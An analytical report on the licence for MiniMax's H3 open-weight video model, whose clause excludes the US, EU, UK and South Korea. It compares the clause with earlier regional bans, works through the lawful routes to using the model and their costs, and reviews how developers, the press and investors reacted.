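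The dispute over training data explains Meta's exclusion of the EU better than the AI Act does, at least for the original decision in 2024. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* suggests that the Act's transparency and compliance requirements led to the exclusion, which is a common explanation. But under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that wants to avoid responsibility for its model inside other companies' products has to rule out the sale of those products in the EU, and Meta's exception for foreign products expressly allows such sales.

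### Was H3 the first to exclude the United States?

Shinku, the Hugging Face user who asked how an American site could host H3, guessed that it was "probably the first model prohibited in USA". Tencent's and Meta's licences are consistent with that guess.

In mid-2025 the Chinese technology company Huawei released a Pangu language model that it had trained on its own chips. Commenters in a forum thread, buyucu's *Huawei releases an open weight model trained on Huawei Ascend GPUs*, noted that its licence also banned installing or using the model in the EU. One found it strange that Huawei had banned the EU but not the US, whose sanctions had been restricting its business for years.

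The nearest American precedent is much smaller. In 2023 Meta blocked people in Illinois and Texas from using a web demonstration of Audiobox, its speech and sound generator. Both states have strict laws on biometric data such as voiceprints.

H3 may well be the first prominent open-weight model whose licence excludes the whole United States. It is impossible to rule out an earlier example from a small developer, because Hugging Face hosts millions of models, many with licences that their developers wrote themselves.

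| Model | Date | Regions excluded | Test | Outputs covered? | Stated reason | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | EU | Domicile or principal place of business | No | Unpredictable EU regulation | Still in force in August 2026 |
| Tencent's HunyuanVideo, 3D 2.0 and 2.1, and Image 3.0 | December 2024 to September 2025 | EU, UK, South Korea | Place | Yes, in the Image 3.0 licence | None in the Image 3.0 licence | Tencent dropped regional limits for a newer language model |
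| Llama 4 | April 2025 | EU | Domicile or principal place of business | No | None in the policy | Still in force in August 2026 |
| Huawei's Pangu | Mid-2025 | EU | Place | Unclear | None known | None known |
| MiniMax H3 | August 2026 | EU, UK, South Korea, US | Place | Yes | Hollywood lawsuit; changing rules on AI video | None known by early December |

### MiniMax's language models

Before H3, MiniMax had restricted how people could use its models for business reasons. The licence for its language model M2.7, released in April, has no territorial clause but forbids all commercial use without written permission (MiniMax, 2026). A student in Paris could run M2.7 freely, while a company in São Paulo needed permission to charge customers for a service built on it. H3's licence requires the student to get permission, but not the company if it earns less than $20 million a year.

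The M2.7 licence was unpopular. In the discussion on MiniMax's Hugging Face page, one user said a draft posted six hours before the release had been "so much more reasonable". Others asked whether they could use M2.7 to write software that they or someone else might later sell. The answer was unclear because the licence defines commercial use as anything "primarily intended for commercial advantage", but also lists coding and application development among the free personal uses.

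Ryan Lee, who handles MiniMax's relations with developers, replied that some companies hosting MiniMax's models had compressed the weights too far, used the wrong settings or even substituted another model, and that customers had blamed MiniMax for the results. Critics answered that MiniMax could use its trademark to allow only competent hosts to offer models under its name, without restricting everyone else.

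Lee also described a disagreement inside the company over whether to release M2.7 openly. He wrote that the licence was the best outcome he could get, and that a mass backlash would make it harder for him to argue for the next release. He was defending an unpopular decision, so he had reason to stress how hard he had fought for openness. But his account suggests that H3's licence may also have been a compromise, with the territorial ban as a condition of releasing the weights at all. MiniMax has not described its internal discussions about H3 that way.

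In June, within about two months of the complaints, MiniMax released M3 under looser terms. The M3 licence required only companies with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to get permission, and again had no territorial clause. Users on MiniMax's page for M3 thanked the company for listening, although one still found the definition of commercial use ambiguous. MiniMax kept the $20 million threshold for H3, so the territorial ban was the main new restriction.

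### Music without a territorial ban

MiniMax released its music generator, Music 3, in August as well. Its licence has the same revenue threshold as H3's but no territorial clause, so people in the regions H3 excludes may run the weights at home. Comfy's licensing page says that Music 3 has its own community licence, not Apache 2.0 as some users thought. MiniMax could therefore have included the territorial ban.

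MiniMax has given no reason for the difference. In its answers about H3, it compares video only with text and code, and doesn't mention music.

The contrast supports MiniMax's explanation for excluding the US, because the lawsuit against the company concerns video. Copyright risk in general can't explain the contrast, because music generators also carry that risk. They can reproduce well-known songs much as H3 can reproduce well-known characters. Record companies have sued AI music developers in the US, and the German rights organisation GEMA has brought cases over music and lyrics.

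The contrast weakens the explanation for the other three markets, because the EU's and South Korea's labelling rules cover artificial sound as well as video. But the rules on sexual images give a reason to treat video more strictly, since a music model can't turn a photograph of someone into a nude image.

The two licences may also have been adapted from different texts. If MiniMax used Tencent's text for video and its own M3 terms for music, the video licence would exclude the EU, UK and South Korea and the music licence would not, even if nobody had compared the risks. There is no direct evidence for this.

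### Video developers that excluded nobody

Other developers have released video models under licences that allow use anywhere. The American start-up Genmo released Mochi 1 in October 2024 under Apache 2.0. Alibaba used the same licence for Wan 2.1 in February 2025 and Wan 2.2 that July. Kandinsky 6.0 followed in 2026 under the MIT licence.

Each of these developers evidently considered the risk of a worldwide release acceptable, but their circumstances differed from MiniMax's. Genmo is based in San Francisco, so it could not have avoided American courts by excluding American users, and unlike MiniMax, it was not being sued by Disney.

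Alibaba is a closer comparison because it is a Chinese company with large businesses abroad. It released Wan 2.2 a few days before 2 August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models began. The Act gives models released before that date until August 2027 to comply, a two-year grace period that H3 did not get. Alibaba has since become less open with its best video models. Wan 3.0, which overtook H3 in editing, was absent from Artificial Analysis's open-weight rankings in November.

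Kandinsky 6.0 had no such grace period. But its developer, Kandinsky Lab, grew out of AI research at Sber, a Russian bank under Western sanctions, and probably has little business in the EU or the US to lose.

Other developers released broadly similar technology without a territorial ban, so MiniMax could have done the same with H3. These examples are stronger evidence against excluding the UK and South Korea than against excluding the US, because none of these developers was fighting a comparable Hollywood lawsuit when it released its model.

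### Enforcement of earlier bans

Meta backed its licence with a technical block. According to Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, European visitors to the Hugging Face pages for Llama 3.2's vision models saw a message that Meta had "disallowed access to this model in the EU". The small text-only models remained available. In *Request for Compliance with EU Regulations*, molbal asked Meta to lift the block and argued that vision models did not in themselves conflict with EU rules.

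The notice referred to downloads "from the European Union", which depends on location, while Meta's policy depends on domicile and principal place of business. The block could therefore have stopped an American visiting Berlin from downloading a model they had permission to use, while letting a German visiting Tokyo download it without permission.

Tencent used the same kind of block for at least one model. SeanYoungxh added the line "extra_gated_eu_disallowed: true" to the settings of the Hugging Face page for Hunyuan3D-2. As its name suggests, the setting covers only the EU, not the UK or South Korea.

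MiniMax could therefore have blocked EU downloads of H3 with one line of text, but blocking US downloads would have required another method, such as checking each access request by hand or hosting the files on its own site.

Tencent's regional ban on HunyuanVideo confused people more than it stopped them. In *Hunyuan License?*, Arunderan, who lives in the EU, noticed that ComfyUI offered the model by default and asked whether he could use it, post the results on YouTube or sell them. He had heard a rumour that a well-known video creator had taken down a clip because of the licence. He was most worried about the first item on Tencent's list of prohibited uses, "Outside the Territory". MiniMax also put this item first on its list.

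Tencent, Meta and Huawei are not known to have sued anyone for using a model in an excluded region. A commenter in the Huawei thread wondered whether a company could write a licence saying that the restriction was there for the company's own protection and that it would not enforce it. That is a fair description of how the bans have worked so far, but developers are unlikely to write such a clause because it would undermine the protection.

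According to its help page in August 2026, Meta still applied the exclusion to the multimodal models of Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4. The first of these had come out nearly two years earlier.

Tencent has dropped regional limits for at least one language model. It released a preview of Hy3 in late April 2026 with geographical restrictions that hindered its adoption, according to VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size*. Tencent released the full version under Apache 2.0 on 6 July (Willison, 2026, *tencent/Hy3*) and invited developers worldwide to download it (Tencent, 2026). It has since been working with Cafe24, an e-commerce company in South Korea, to offer the model to businesses there.

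Tencent also moved its translation model Hy-MT2 to Apache 2.0 after a user attacked its licence in a Hugging Face discussion titled *You open-sourced my ass*. The user objected to the limit on large companies, the ban on improving other models and the choice of Hong Kong courts, but did not mention excluded regions. The change is therefore weak evidence that complaints can end a territorial ban.

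Hy3 is a more useful precedent for H3. Tencent removed the restrictions about ten weeks after the preview, while the EU was still amending the AI Act and before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Tencent evidently didn't need the "regulatory clarity" that MiniMax is waiting for. But Hy3 produces text, and its new licence does not change the terms for HunyuanVideo or HunyuanImage 3.0.

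## How H3 is used in the excluded countries

People in the US, the EU, the UK and South Korea have three lawful ways to use H3. They can pay for clips from a hosted service, apply to MiniMax for permission to run the weights, or buy a licence from Comfy, the American company behind ComfyUI. American groups have built some of the best-known additions to H3, and at least one of these groups reportedly has MiniMax's permission. Nobody has published a count of people who run the weights in these markets without permission.

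### Paying for clips

The hosted API is the simplest way for most businesses in Chicago or Berlin to use H3, because the Community License doesn't restrict where they show the clips they generate. But they don't receive the weights, so they can't fine-tune the model or run it offline.

MiniMax's *Terms of Service* (2026) cover every MiniMax account and incorporate separate terms for each product, which take priority if the two conflict. The Open Platform terms cover API customers, and the Hailuo video app has its own terms. Someone who signs up on behalf of a company also binds the company to the terms.

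Under the Open Platform terms, customers own their clips but let MiniMax use them to improve its services. According to Atlas Cloud, MiniMax's promise to defend customers against copyright and patent claims also excludes claims that arise from combining the service with something MiniMax didn't supply, and claims over use that continues after a notice to stop. If an agency mixed H3 footage with animation from another AI model and a rights holder objected to the combined scene, MiniMax could decline to defend the agency, which would have no other remedy against MiniMax.

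Customers can choose the US as their service region, but the terms then exclude technical data covered by US arms-export rules and health records covered by the medical privacy law HIPAA. A hospital may therefore be unable to upload footage of patients.

Other companies resell the hosted model. Vercel, an American cloud company, charges from $0.08 a second and gives users who haven't paid $5 of credit every 30 days, enough for about a minute of video at that price. Pika, an American company with its own video models, has also sold H3 clips to developers. Vercel makes customers accept MiniMax's terms, but whether MiniMax will defend those customers in court depends on what the reseller has arranged.

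Comfy also runs H3 on its own cloud service. Plans start at $20 a month, or less with yearly billing, and include commercial rights to the results. According to Comfy's *Pricing*, subscribers who pay $35 or more can import their own models and LoRAs. MiniMax's API doesn't offer this, so Comfy's service may suit an American studio that wants a house style. The studio would still need permission to train the LoRA on its own machines.

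In its general terms, MiniMax reserves the right to suspend or discontinue a service at any time, subject to that product's terms, and warns that availability may depend on location. If MiniMax closed the API, an API customer in Berlin would lose access, but a studio in São Paulo could keep using its downloaded copy.

### Applying to MiniMax

Anyone in an excluded country who wants to run the weights can fill in MiniMax's application form. Atlas Cloud reported that MiniMax's developer relations lead has told individuals to enter "Personal/None" as their company name.

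MiniMax has promised to check each applicant's plans and safeguards, but its developer relations lead wrote that access is automatic. He may have meant access to the files rather than permission to use them commercially. An applicant with a business to protect would therefore be safer with written confirmation of what MiniMax has authorised.

MiniMax has not published a sample authorisation or mentioned a fee. The safest assumption is that an authorisation lifts the territorial ban for the use the applicant described and leaves the rest of the Community License in place. The applicant would still have to display the name "MiniMax H3" in a commercial product, avoid training other models on the clips, and cover claims against MiniMax.

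It is also unclear whether permission for one excluded country extends to the others. MiniMax asks applicants in the US, the EU, the UK and South Korea for safeguards that meet local requirements. A Chicago studio that wants to show its clips in London should ask for permission that names both the US and the UK.

### Buying a licence from Comfy

Comfy announced in late August that it had become the only official reseller of commercial licences for H3. Its licences let a company run the model on its own hardware, fine-tune it, use it in work for clients and sell the results. They also cover MiniMax's audio and music models.

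The two plans differ in more than price:

| | Professional | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Price | From $5,000 a month | Negotiated |
| Video included | About 46,250 seconds a month | Negotiated |
| Extra video | $0.036 a second | Negotiated |
| Users | Up to 10 | No limit |
| Model versions | The released weights | All versions, including undistilled weights |
| Minimum term | One month | 12 months |

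Professional customers get the same kind of weights that anyone can download, so they are paying for permission rather than a better model.

Comfy doesn't allow licensees to resell or sublicense H3, offer it to others as a service, or run a marketplace. A start-up in Berlin that wants to run H3 for customers would have to negotiate with MiniMax directly or forward those customers' requests to a hosted API.

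Comfy sells the licences worldwide but doesn't name the excluded countries in its announcement, help page or price list. The licences almost certainly cover use in the US, because Comfy is an American company and would struggle to sell many to Americans otherwise. Buyers should still check that the contract names the countries where they will run H3 and show the clips.

The licence makes financial sense only for heavy users. The included video works out at $0.108 a second, which is more than the $0.08 that the API costs at 768 pixels, and the licensee must supply the computers. Since extra video costs less, the licence eventually becomes cheaper:

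| Video per month | API at $0.08 a second | Professional licence, without hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) | $800 | $5,000 |
| 46,250 seconds (12.8 hours) | $3,700 | $5,000 |
| 75,800 seconds (21 hours) | $6,064 | $6,064 |
| 150,000 seconds (42 hours) | $12,000 | $8,735 |

Renting hardware raises the break-even point to roughly 27 hours of video a month. Comfy charges $4.54 an hour for an RTX PRO 6000 card, and the four-step version of H3 took 76 seconds on such a card to make a ten-second clip, which adds about a cent per second of video. Few small studios make that much video, so most would need another reason to want the licence, such as training H3 on a client's characters or keeping an unannounced product off MiniMax's servers.

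### Does every business need to pay?

Comfy says anyone who runs H3 locally for business needs a commercial licence, which conflicts with the $20 million threshold in the Community License. MiniMax may have changed the licence, Comfy may have meant only the excluded countries, or Comfy may be wrong.

The evidence suggests that the licence terms have not changed. On 4 November, more than two months after Comfy's announcement, 江 still described commercial use as free below $20 million in the permitted countries, with separate authorisation required for larger companies and for use in the four excluded markets. MiniMax has not announced a change.

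Comfy offers the licences worldwide and says commercial use requires one, without mentioning location, so it doesn't appear to mean only the excluded countries either. ComfyUI Wiki's *Comfy Is Now the Official Reseller of MiniMax H3 Commercial Licenses* (2026) likewise describes the weights as free for anyone to use non-commercially.

So the two accounts really do disagree, and the Community License should prevail because it is MiniMax's own grant of rights. A reseller's help page can't withdraw a permission that MiniMax has given. The differences look like this:

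| Who runs H3 locally | Under the Community License | According to Comfy |
|---|---|---|
| Small studio in São Paulo | Free | Must buy a licence |
| Small studio in Chicago | Needs separate permission | Must buy a licence |
| Hobbyist in São Paulo | Free | Free |
| Hobbyist in Chicago | Needs separate permission | Free |

Comfy's advice could lead the São Paulo studio to pay $60,000 a year for rights it already has. It also misleads the Chicago hobbyist, because the territorial ban covers non-commercial use too. The advice is nearly right only for the Chicago studio, which needs permission whatever its revenue but could also apply to MiniMax directly.

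MiniMax may want to charge all commercial users and may have told Comfy so. But it would then have to change the licence.

### What American groups have built

A team connected with Nvidia built Open-H3-Regenerate-2K, which regenerates low-resolution video at 2K or 4K. It is a substitute for the stage MiniMax has kept on its own servers.

江 reports that the Nvidia-linked team worked under a licence from MiniMax, but doesn't quote either company or describe the terms. 江 also says the team wanted to make high-resolution regeneration more efficient, but gives no figures for the project's speed or picture quality. The permission is plausible, since MiniMax benefits when a well-known chipmaker's engineers improve its model, but the only public evidence for it is one trade report.

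Pika trained H3 further to make Pika H3 Flex, which needs fewer steps to generate a clip and gives professional users more control. In late November, it scored 35 points below H3 for text-to-video. Voters should therefore prefer it to H3 about 45% of the time, which is a small loss if it is much faster.

Pika's permission is less clear than the Nvidia-linked team's. 江 writes that "Nvidia and other" projects involved licensing, but doesn't name Pika. Selling H3 clips through a hosted service wouldn't have given Pika the right to modify the weights in the US. A standard licence from Comfy wouldn't seem to cover publishing a modified model either, because it bars sublicensing. If Pika has permission, it probably negotiated with MiniMax directly.

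The same question affects people who download H3 Flex. A Texan who gets the model from Pika still has a modified copy of MiniMax's weights. Unless Pika's agreement lets it pass on US rights, the Texan would also need MiniMax's permission, even though an American company published the model.

FastVideo, an open-source project from the Hao AI Lab at the University of California San Diego, has worked with partners to speed up H3 using sparse attention and distillation, which trains a model to finish in fewer steps. According to vLLM's guide, a version called FastH3 VSA makes 15 seconds of 1344 × 768 video with stereo sound in 10.8 seconds on eight B300 chips. The standard model takes about 113 seconds on the same number of chips. FastH3 VSA therefore generates video faster than it plays, which would be necessary for live or interactive use.

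The name points to FastVideo, since the group had earlier released fast versions of Alibaba's Wan models as FastWan and developed video sparse attention (VSA). If so, researchers in an excluded country supplied something that MiniMax trained into H3 but left out of its released code. 江 doesn't mention a licence for FastVideo. The group may have applied through the form, or a partner outside the US may have run the model, but public sources don't establish whether either happened.

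Researchers outside the excluded countries face fewer licensing questions. In *H3-World*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned H3 into a video world that a user can steer with game controls. They work at Tencent and universities in Singapore and Hong Kong, all in the Applicable Territory. Instead of retraining the whole model, they trained a LoRA with 0.199% as many parameters as H3, using 7,872 gameplay clips. They gave each short stretch of video a written instruction, such as "camera pans right slowly", and blocked it from directly influencing other stretches.

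In one test, the camera had to pan left and then sharply right. The researchers measured horizontal movement in the picture, with positive numbers for a pan to the left. Unmodified H3, with the whole instruction in its prompt, scored 0.0 in the first part and −17.3 in the second, so it missed the left pan. H3-World scored +52.7 and −106.0. The team published its code and model. Tencent may have needed MiniMax's authorisation because of its size. The Singapore and Hong Kong universities could do this work under the standard licence, but a university in San Diego could not.

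### What 24 million downloads measure

The 24 million downloads that 江 reported for about the first three weeks of H3's release can't all have been full copies of the model going to new users. The smallest set of files for ComfyUI is 42.5 GB, so 24 million complete sets would total about a billion gigabytes. Servers would have had to send an average of 490 GB every second to deliver that in 24 days.

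Hugging Face's download count measures requests for certain files, not the number of people who download a model. A rented server that fetches the model every time it starts can add a download each time, and so can an automated test. The count also depends on how the uploader splits the model into files. Comfy hosts a repackaged copy of H3 with separate files for the generator, the encoder and the two autoencoders. If each of these counts, one person who installs the model once adds at least four downloads.

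Comfy's copy may account for most of the 24 million downloads. ComfyUI Wiki reported at the end of August that people had downloaded H3 through Comfy nearly 20 million times. If that figure uses the same method and is part of the total, about five in six downloads came through a company in the US, where the standard licence grants no rights. Comfy presumably had MiniMax's agreement, since it had H3 running on the day of release and soon became MiniMax's reseller.

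Neither figure shows where the people downloading H3 live, so neither shows how many Americans or Europeans have the weights, let alone use them. Download counts also leave out copies that people pass to each other, and they include people who tried the model once and deleted it.

The more than 300 public derivatives are better evidence of serious interest, because someone had to prepare and publish each one. But the total may include both newly trained models like H3-World and copies converted to lower precision, which take far less work. It may also leave out useful projects that aren't new sets of weights, such as h3.c, a program that the Italian programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, known as antirez, wrote to run H3 on Macs with Apple's own chips.

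### Access controls and enforcement

When MiniMax released H3, it relied on the licence alone to restrict use. It has since added an access request to its Hugging Face page, but the request applies only there and doesn't affect copies that people already had or derivatives that other developers host.

There is no public sign that MiniMax has sued anyone, demanded a model's removal or sent a warning over use in an excluded country. Some of this could have happened privately, because companies often settle licence disputes by letter. Still, several American projects based on H3 were so prominent that MiniMax must have known about them, and the Chinese trade press presented them as successes for the company.

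MiniMax has good reason to prefer licensing to lawsuits. A company that builds on H3 can become a customer, and suing it would discourage others from trying the model. Selling a licence also avoids having a court decide whether MiniMax holds enforceable rights in the weights.

### A weak barrier that can still sell licences

The ban puts the most pressure on small and medium-sized businesses. Individuals using H3 at home face little risk of enforcement, and a large company such as Nvidia can negotiate, but smaller businesses have neither advantage. For example, a ten-person agency in Chicago must pay, apply or use the API for work that a similar agency in São Paulo can do for free on its own machines.

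This gives MiniMax something to sell to companies far below the $20 million threshold. One hundred Professional licences would bring in at least $6 million a year, or about 8% of MiniMax's 2025 revenue, before Comfy took its share. Neither company has said how many they have sold.

江 presents separate permission for the excluded regions as part of H3's business model, alongside the API and custom work for large companies. Selling permission is a result of the ban, but it was probably not the main reason for it. MiniMax faced a lawsuit and new European rules when it wrote the licence, and it apparently took three of the four exclusions from Tencent's text. Comfy announced its licences almost four weeks after the release. If MiniMax had planned the ban mainly to charge Americans, it would probably have had a price ready on the first day.

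The sales seem inconsistent with MiniMax's stated reasons. MiniMax promised permission to applicants who commit to strong safeguards, yet Comfy's help page lists no such condition for H3. The contract may contain one, but Comfy's public offer mostly covers users, volume and commercial rights.

Paid licences for American companies could also make MiniMax's position in the US harder to defend. A claim of vicarious infringement depends on profit and control, and free downloads gave MiniMax little of either. A licence that charges by the second of video provides the profit, and if MiniMax or Comfy can cancel it when a customer misuses the model, that may help to show control.

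## How developers, the press and the industry reacted

Developers praised the H3 model and criticised its licence, sometimes in the same discussion. They mainly complained that MiniMax had advertised an open release before telling them who couldn't use it. Several news outlets covered the release without mentioning the exclusions, and MiniMax's share price rose.

### Promoted as open

The most detailed complaint appeared on Hugging Face by 4 August, below MiniMax's answers about the licence. The writer appreciated the company's transparency but asked why it had built "so much hype" around open weights without first making the limits clear. The writer argued that developers in the four excluded markets were a substantial part of the community whose support MiniMax was seeking. The comment ended by asking for a realistic timeline for lifting the ban and an explanation of what a hobbyist would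 have to show to get a licence.

The complaint is fair. MiniMax called H3 "An Open Model" in the title of its launch post on 31 July, and hinted at restrictions only by saying the release would be subject to applicable laws. Readers could not have guessed from this that the licence would exclude 30 countries. MiniMax had known about the Hollywood lawsuit for ten months by then. Its lawyers may still have been deciding that weekend which countries to exclude, but the company could have warned that some might be left out.

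The advertising also led people in permitted countries to expect too much of the download. Atlas Cloud points out that the 2K clips in MiniMax's marketing came from the stage that the company kept on its own servers.

MiniMax's Ryan Lee replied to a user called Slyrox, who apparently wrote the complaint. Lee's whole answer was "apply will auto get access" and a link to the application form. He addressed the hobbyist's problem but not the timeline or the advertising.

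Critics on Reddit went further, in a thread that called H3 "actually a closed source model". Atlas Cloud sells hosted access, but its reply was reasonable. It said people were using "open" to mean that they could download the model, use it commercially, or run it where they lived. The thread was wrong about the download but had a point about the other two. Still, a developer in Munich who respects the licence can't use H3's weights, just as they can't use Seedance's, which ByteDance has never released.

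### A form for companies

The application form required a company name, and one user without a company asked what to enter so that MiniMax would issue the authorisation to them "as a natural person". Atlas Cloud reported on 5 August that Lee had suggested "Personal/None". That lets a hobbyist submit the form, but an entry in the company name field is poor evidence that the applicant holds a valid permission in their own name.

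Another commenter wondered why the form was on Feishu instead of Hugging Face or MiniMax's own site. ByteDance owns Feishu, so people applying to use H3 were sending their details through software made by its main rival. MiniMax replied that it would move the form to its own domain "very soon".

### Automatic access and the promise of review

Lee's reply is hard to reconcile with MiniMax's promise to review each applicant's plans and safeguards. If approval is automatic, MiniMax isn't reviewing applications, and a hobbyist in Chicago would only have to register to use the model.

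Lee may have been describing a separate arrangement for individuals. The complaint included a question about hobbyists and independent developers, and MiniMax could reasonably approve them immediately and scrutinise only companies with customers. But it has not announced such a policy. The policy would also mean checking businesses, which have lawyers and reputations to protect, while approving individuals, whose use is hardest to observe, without checks.

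Automatic approval could also weaken MiniMax's position in court. The company could no longer tell the Hollywood studios that it had given Americans no permission to run the weights, because every approved American applicant would have permission, based on a promise that nobody checked. The studios' lawyers could ask how many applicants MiniMax had approved and whether it had ever turned anyone down.

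If Lee meant only access to the files, the promise of review could still be true, but his answer would have been of little use because people in the excluded countries could already download H3.

### A ban for people who obey it

The commenter who pointed out that only companies would obey the ban also asked how MiniMax would check that licensees weren't misusing the model. Another wrote, "Too bad I can't read", presumably joking about ignoring the terms. MiniMax did not answer either of them directly.

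How much this objection matters depends on what the ban is for. The ban can reduce MiniMax's legal exposure even if thousands of hobbyists ignore it, because studios and regulators are most likely to notice businesses with public products, and those businesses tend to read licences. It is very weak protection against abuse, since someone prepared to make a sexual deepfake of a neighbour is unlikely to be deterred by a territorial restriction.

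### "Not yet", three months later

MiniMax set no date for ending the ban, but it described the open weights as "temporarily limited" and promised to listen to affected developers.

On 10 November MiniMax published its next related release, H3-Image, which generates and edits still pictures. Its community licence kept the same four exclusions, according to EconoTimes' *MiniMax H3-Image License Restricts Use Across Four Markets* (2026). As with H3, anyone could download the weights from Hugging Face, and MiniMax also sold access through its API.

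This doesn't prove that the original promise was insincere, since the lawsuit was still going on in November and the EU had only just begun enforcing its rules. But MiniMax had justified the limits by saying that video models faced a harder regulatory environment than text or code, and it has now applied them to a model that makes no video. Its real concern may be images of recognisable people and characters, still or moving. That would also fit with its music model having no territorial ban. For developers waiting for the exclusions to end, the new licence is a better guide than MiniMax's use of the word "temporarily".

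### Those who were grateful anyway

Many developers on Hugging Face responded warmly. In *Any plans to release a non-distilled base model for training?*, one compared MiniMax to Prometheus for handing over a power that others had been "gatekeeping". In *This is currently the best open‑source video model*, another thanked "great Chinese friends" for the release.

Both developers then raised technical complaints. The first wanted the undistilled weights because many people were struggling to train the released version on new concepts. Reference images and clips helped but could not fully replace training. The second had found that H3's visual autoencoder processes material in small, fixed-size chunks, which left powerful graphics cards partly idle.

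Others accepted the ban once they knew the reason for it. Shinku, who said they were not American, had asked whether Americans could use H3. After reading MiniMax's explanation, Shinku said it explained everything and closed the discussion. In the main licence thread, a developer offered Lee free help with anything from code to data collection.

The grateful comments don't show that developers in the excluded countries approved of the terms. Most of the writers don't say where they live, and it is easy to be grateful in a country where the licence permits use. MiniMax could impose an unpopular restriction without losing its following because people wanted a strong video model that they could run and alter themselves, and no equally good alternative had a looser licence.

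### What the press told its readers

Whether readers learned about the exclusions depended largely on which article they happened to open.

| Source | Date | Main subject | Mentions the excluded countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yicai | 3 August | The open release | No |
| 智东西 | 3 August | Editing rank and 16 launch partners | No |
| 快科技, on 凤凰网科技 | 3 August | The ban on Americans | Yes |
| CBINEWS | 4 August | Copyright and the exclusions | Yes |
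| Willison | 4 August | Running H3 on a laptop | No |
| 아이뉴스24 | 5 August | Limits in South Korea, the US and the EU | Yes |
| The Decoder | Early August | An open model topping a video ranking | No |

Yicai's item was only a few lines long, so its omission of the licence restrictions means little. In a longer article, 智东西 tested the model, gave the address of the download page and ended by celebrating a complete path from downloading H3 to building applications with it. That was broadly true for readers in China, where the licence permits use. Support from Chinese chipmakers such as Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren also mattered more to them in practice than a restriction on Americans.

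The omission of the regional ban matters more at The Decoder, a German outlet. It warned readers that MiniMax had kept two components closed, and called the $20 million revenue limit the "one catch" in the licence. A small German company could have concluded from this that it was free to use the weights commercially, but the licence gave it no right to use them in the EU at all.

DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch referred to the licence in its headline, *Minimax's State-of-the-Art Video Model Is Only Minimally Open*. It praised H3 for setting a new standard in video generation and editing but called the restrictions "unexpected", which supports the developers' complaint about the launch.

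An hour after 智东西's article appeared on the Phoenix portal, 凤凰网科技 carried a very different one by 快科技. It reported Americans' complaints that they couldn't even download H3, and quoted Lee's explanation on X that the US restriction came from the Hollywood lawsuit. 快科技 concluded that there was no conspiracy and that America was to blame because American companies had brought the suit.

The next morning the Chinese IT trade site CBINEWS (2026) made almost the same argument in *由于版权问题，MiniMax H3被迫取消欧美地区开源*. It called the exclusion defensive and denied that it had a geopolitical motive.

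The lawsuit gave MiniMax a reason for caution, as both articles say, but they make the decision sound less voluntary than it was. No court had ordered MiniMax to exclude Americans, and the company chose to keep selling them the hosted service. Neither article explains the other three exclusions. CBINEWS's headline attributes the European one to copyright, but MiniMax attributes it to changing regulation. In Australia, Alex Colville's newsletter had presented the same clause as MiniMax locking out the West. Each account holds one side responsible for a decision that depended on both the studios' lawsuit and MiniMax's response to it.

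In South Korea, *中 미니맥스, 최신 영상 AI 모델 'H3' 韓·美·EU 사용 제한* (박, 2026), published by the news site 아이뉴스24, relayed a report by Hong Kong's South China Morning Post. The Korean article gave a fuller account than the Chinese articles, covering the application process, the worldwide API and the regulatory reasons as well as the lawsuit. A company representative said new rules on likenesses, copyright, content safety and distribution might affect the model, but named no Korean law.

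The Hong Kong paper also described a wider pattern of Chinese AI companies tightening their licences in major markets as copyright suits multiplied. H3 fits the pattern, but the evidence for a trend is mixed. Tencent had already excluded three of the same markets in 2024, and by July 2026 it had dropped its regional limits for a new language model.

The articles from 快科技, CBINEWS and 박 all rely on MiniMax for the explanation. None quotes a regulator or film studio, so readers could not tell whether the authorities in the excluded countries had asked for such a ban or thought it necessary.

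### Investors and partners

MiniMax's shares rose by more than 14% at one point on 31 July. In *MiniMax发布开源全模态模型H3*, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026) attributed the jump to H3's launch and stressed the model's low price of 0.8 yuan a second. The shares had been falling after early investors became free to sell and MiniMax cut its prices. On the morning of 3 August they were up more than 10% again, at HK$249.40, according to 钛媒体's *天下苦闭源模型久矣，MiniMax要做多模态领域的Deepseek*. The article described MiniMax as aiming to become the DeepSeek of multimodal AI, a reference to the Chinese company known for its open language models.

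These gains don't show that investors approved of the ban. The first came before the licence existed. The second came hours before 快科技 reported the exclusions, and the Hong Kong market had closed by then. Investors also had little financial reason to object, because MiniMax could still charge customers in all four markets for hosted clips.

American companies also took part in the launch. Besides AMD and Intel, the launch partners that 智东西 listed include Hugging Face, ComfyUI and the cloud platform fal. MiniMax must have given at least some of them the model early for their software to be ready on launch day. Comfy later began selling licences for H3.

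By December, MiniMax was presenting the release as a success. At a partner event on 6 December, it reported 205 million downloads in four months, 1,893 derivative repositories and use by more than 100 universities and laboratories, according to DoNews' *MiniMax H3开源视频模型下载量破2.05亿* (2026), a brief that the site labels as machine-generated. Downloads averaged about 26 a second over the previous 30 days, more than twice the rate of the first three weeks.

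The number of derivatives, a better sign of serious interest than downloads, had grown about sixfold since August. The complaints about the licence evidently did not stop developers from building on H3, though DoNews does not break the number down by country.
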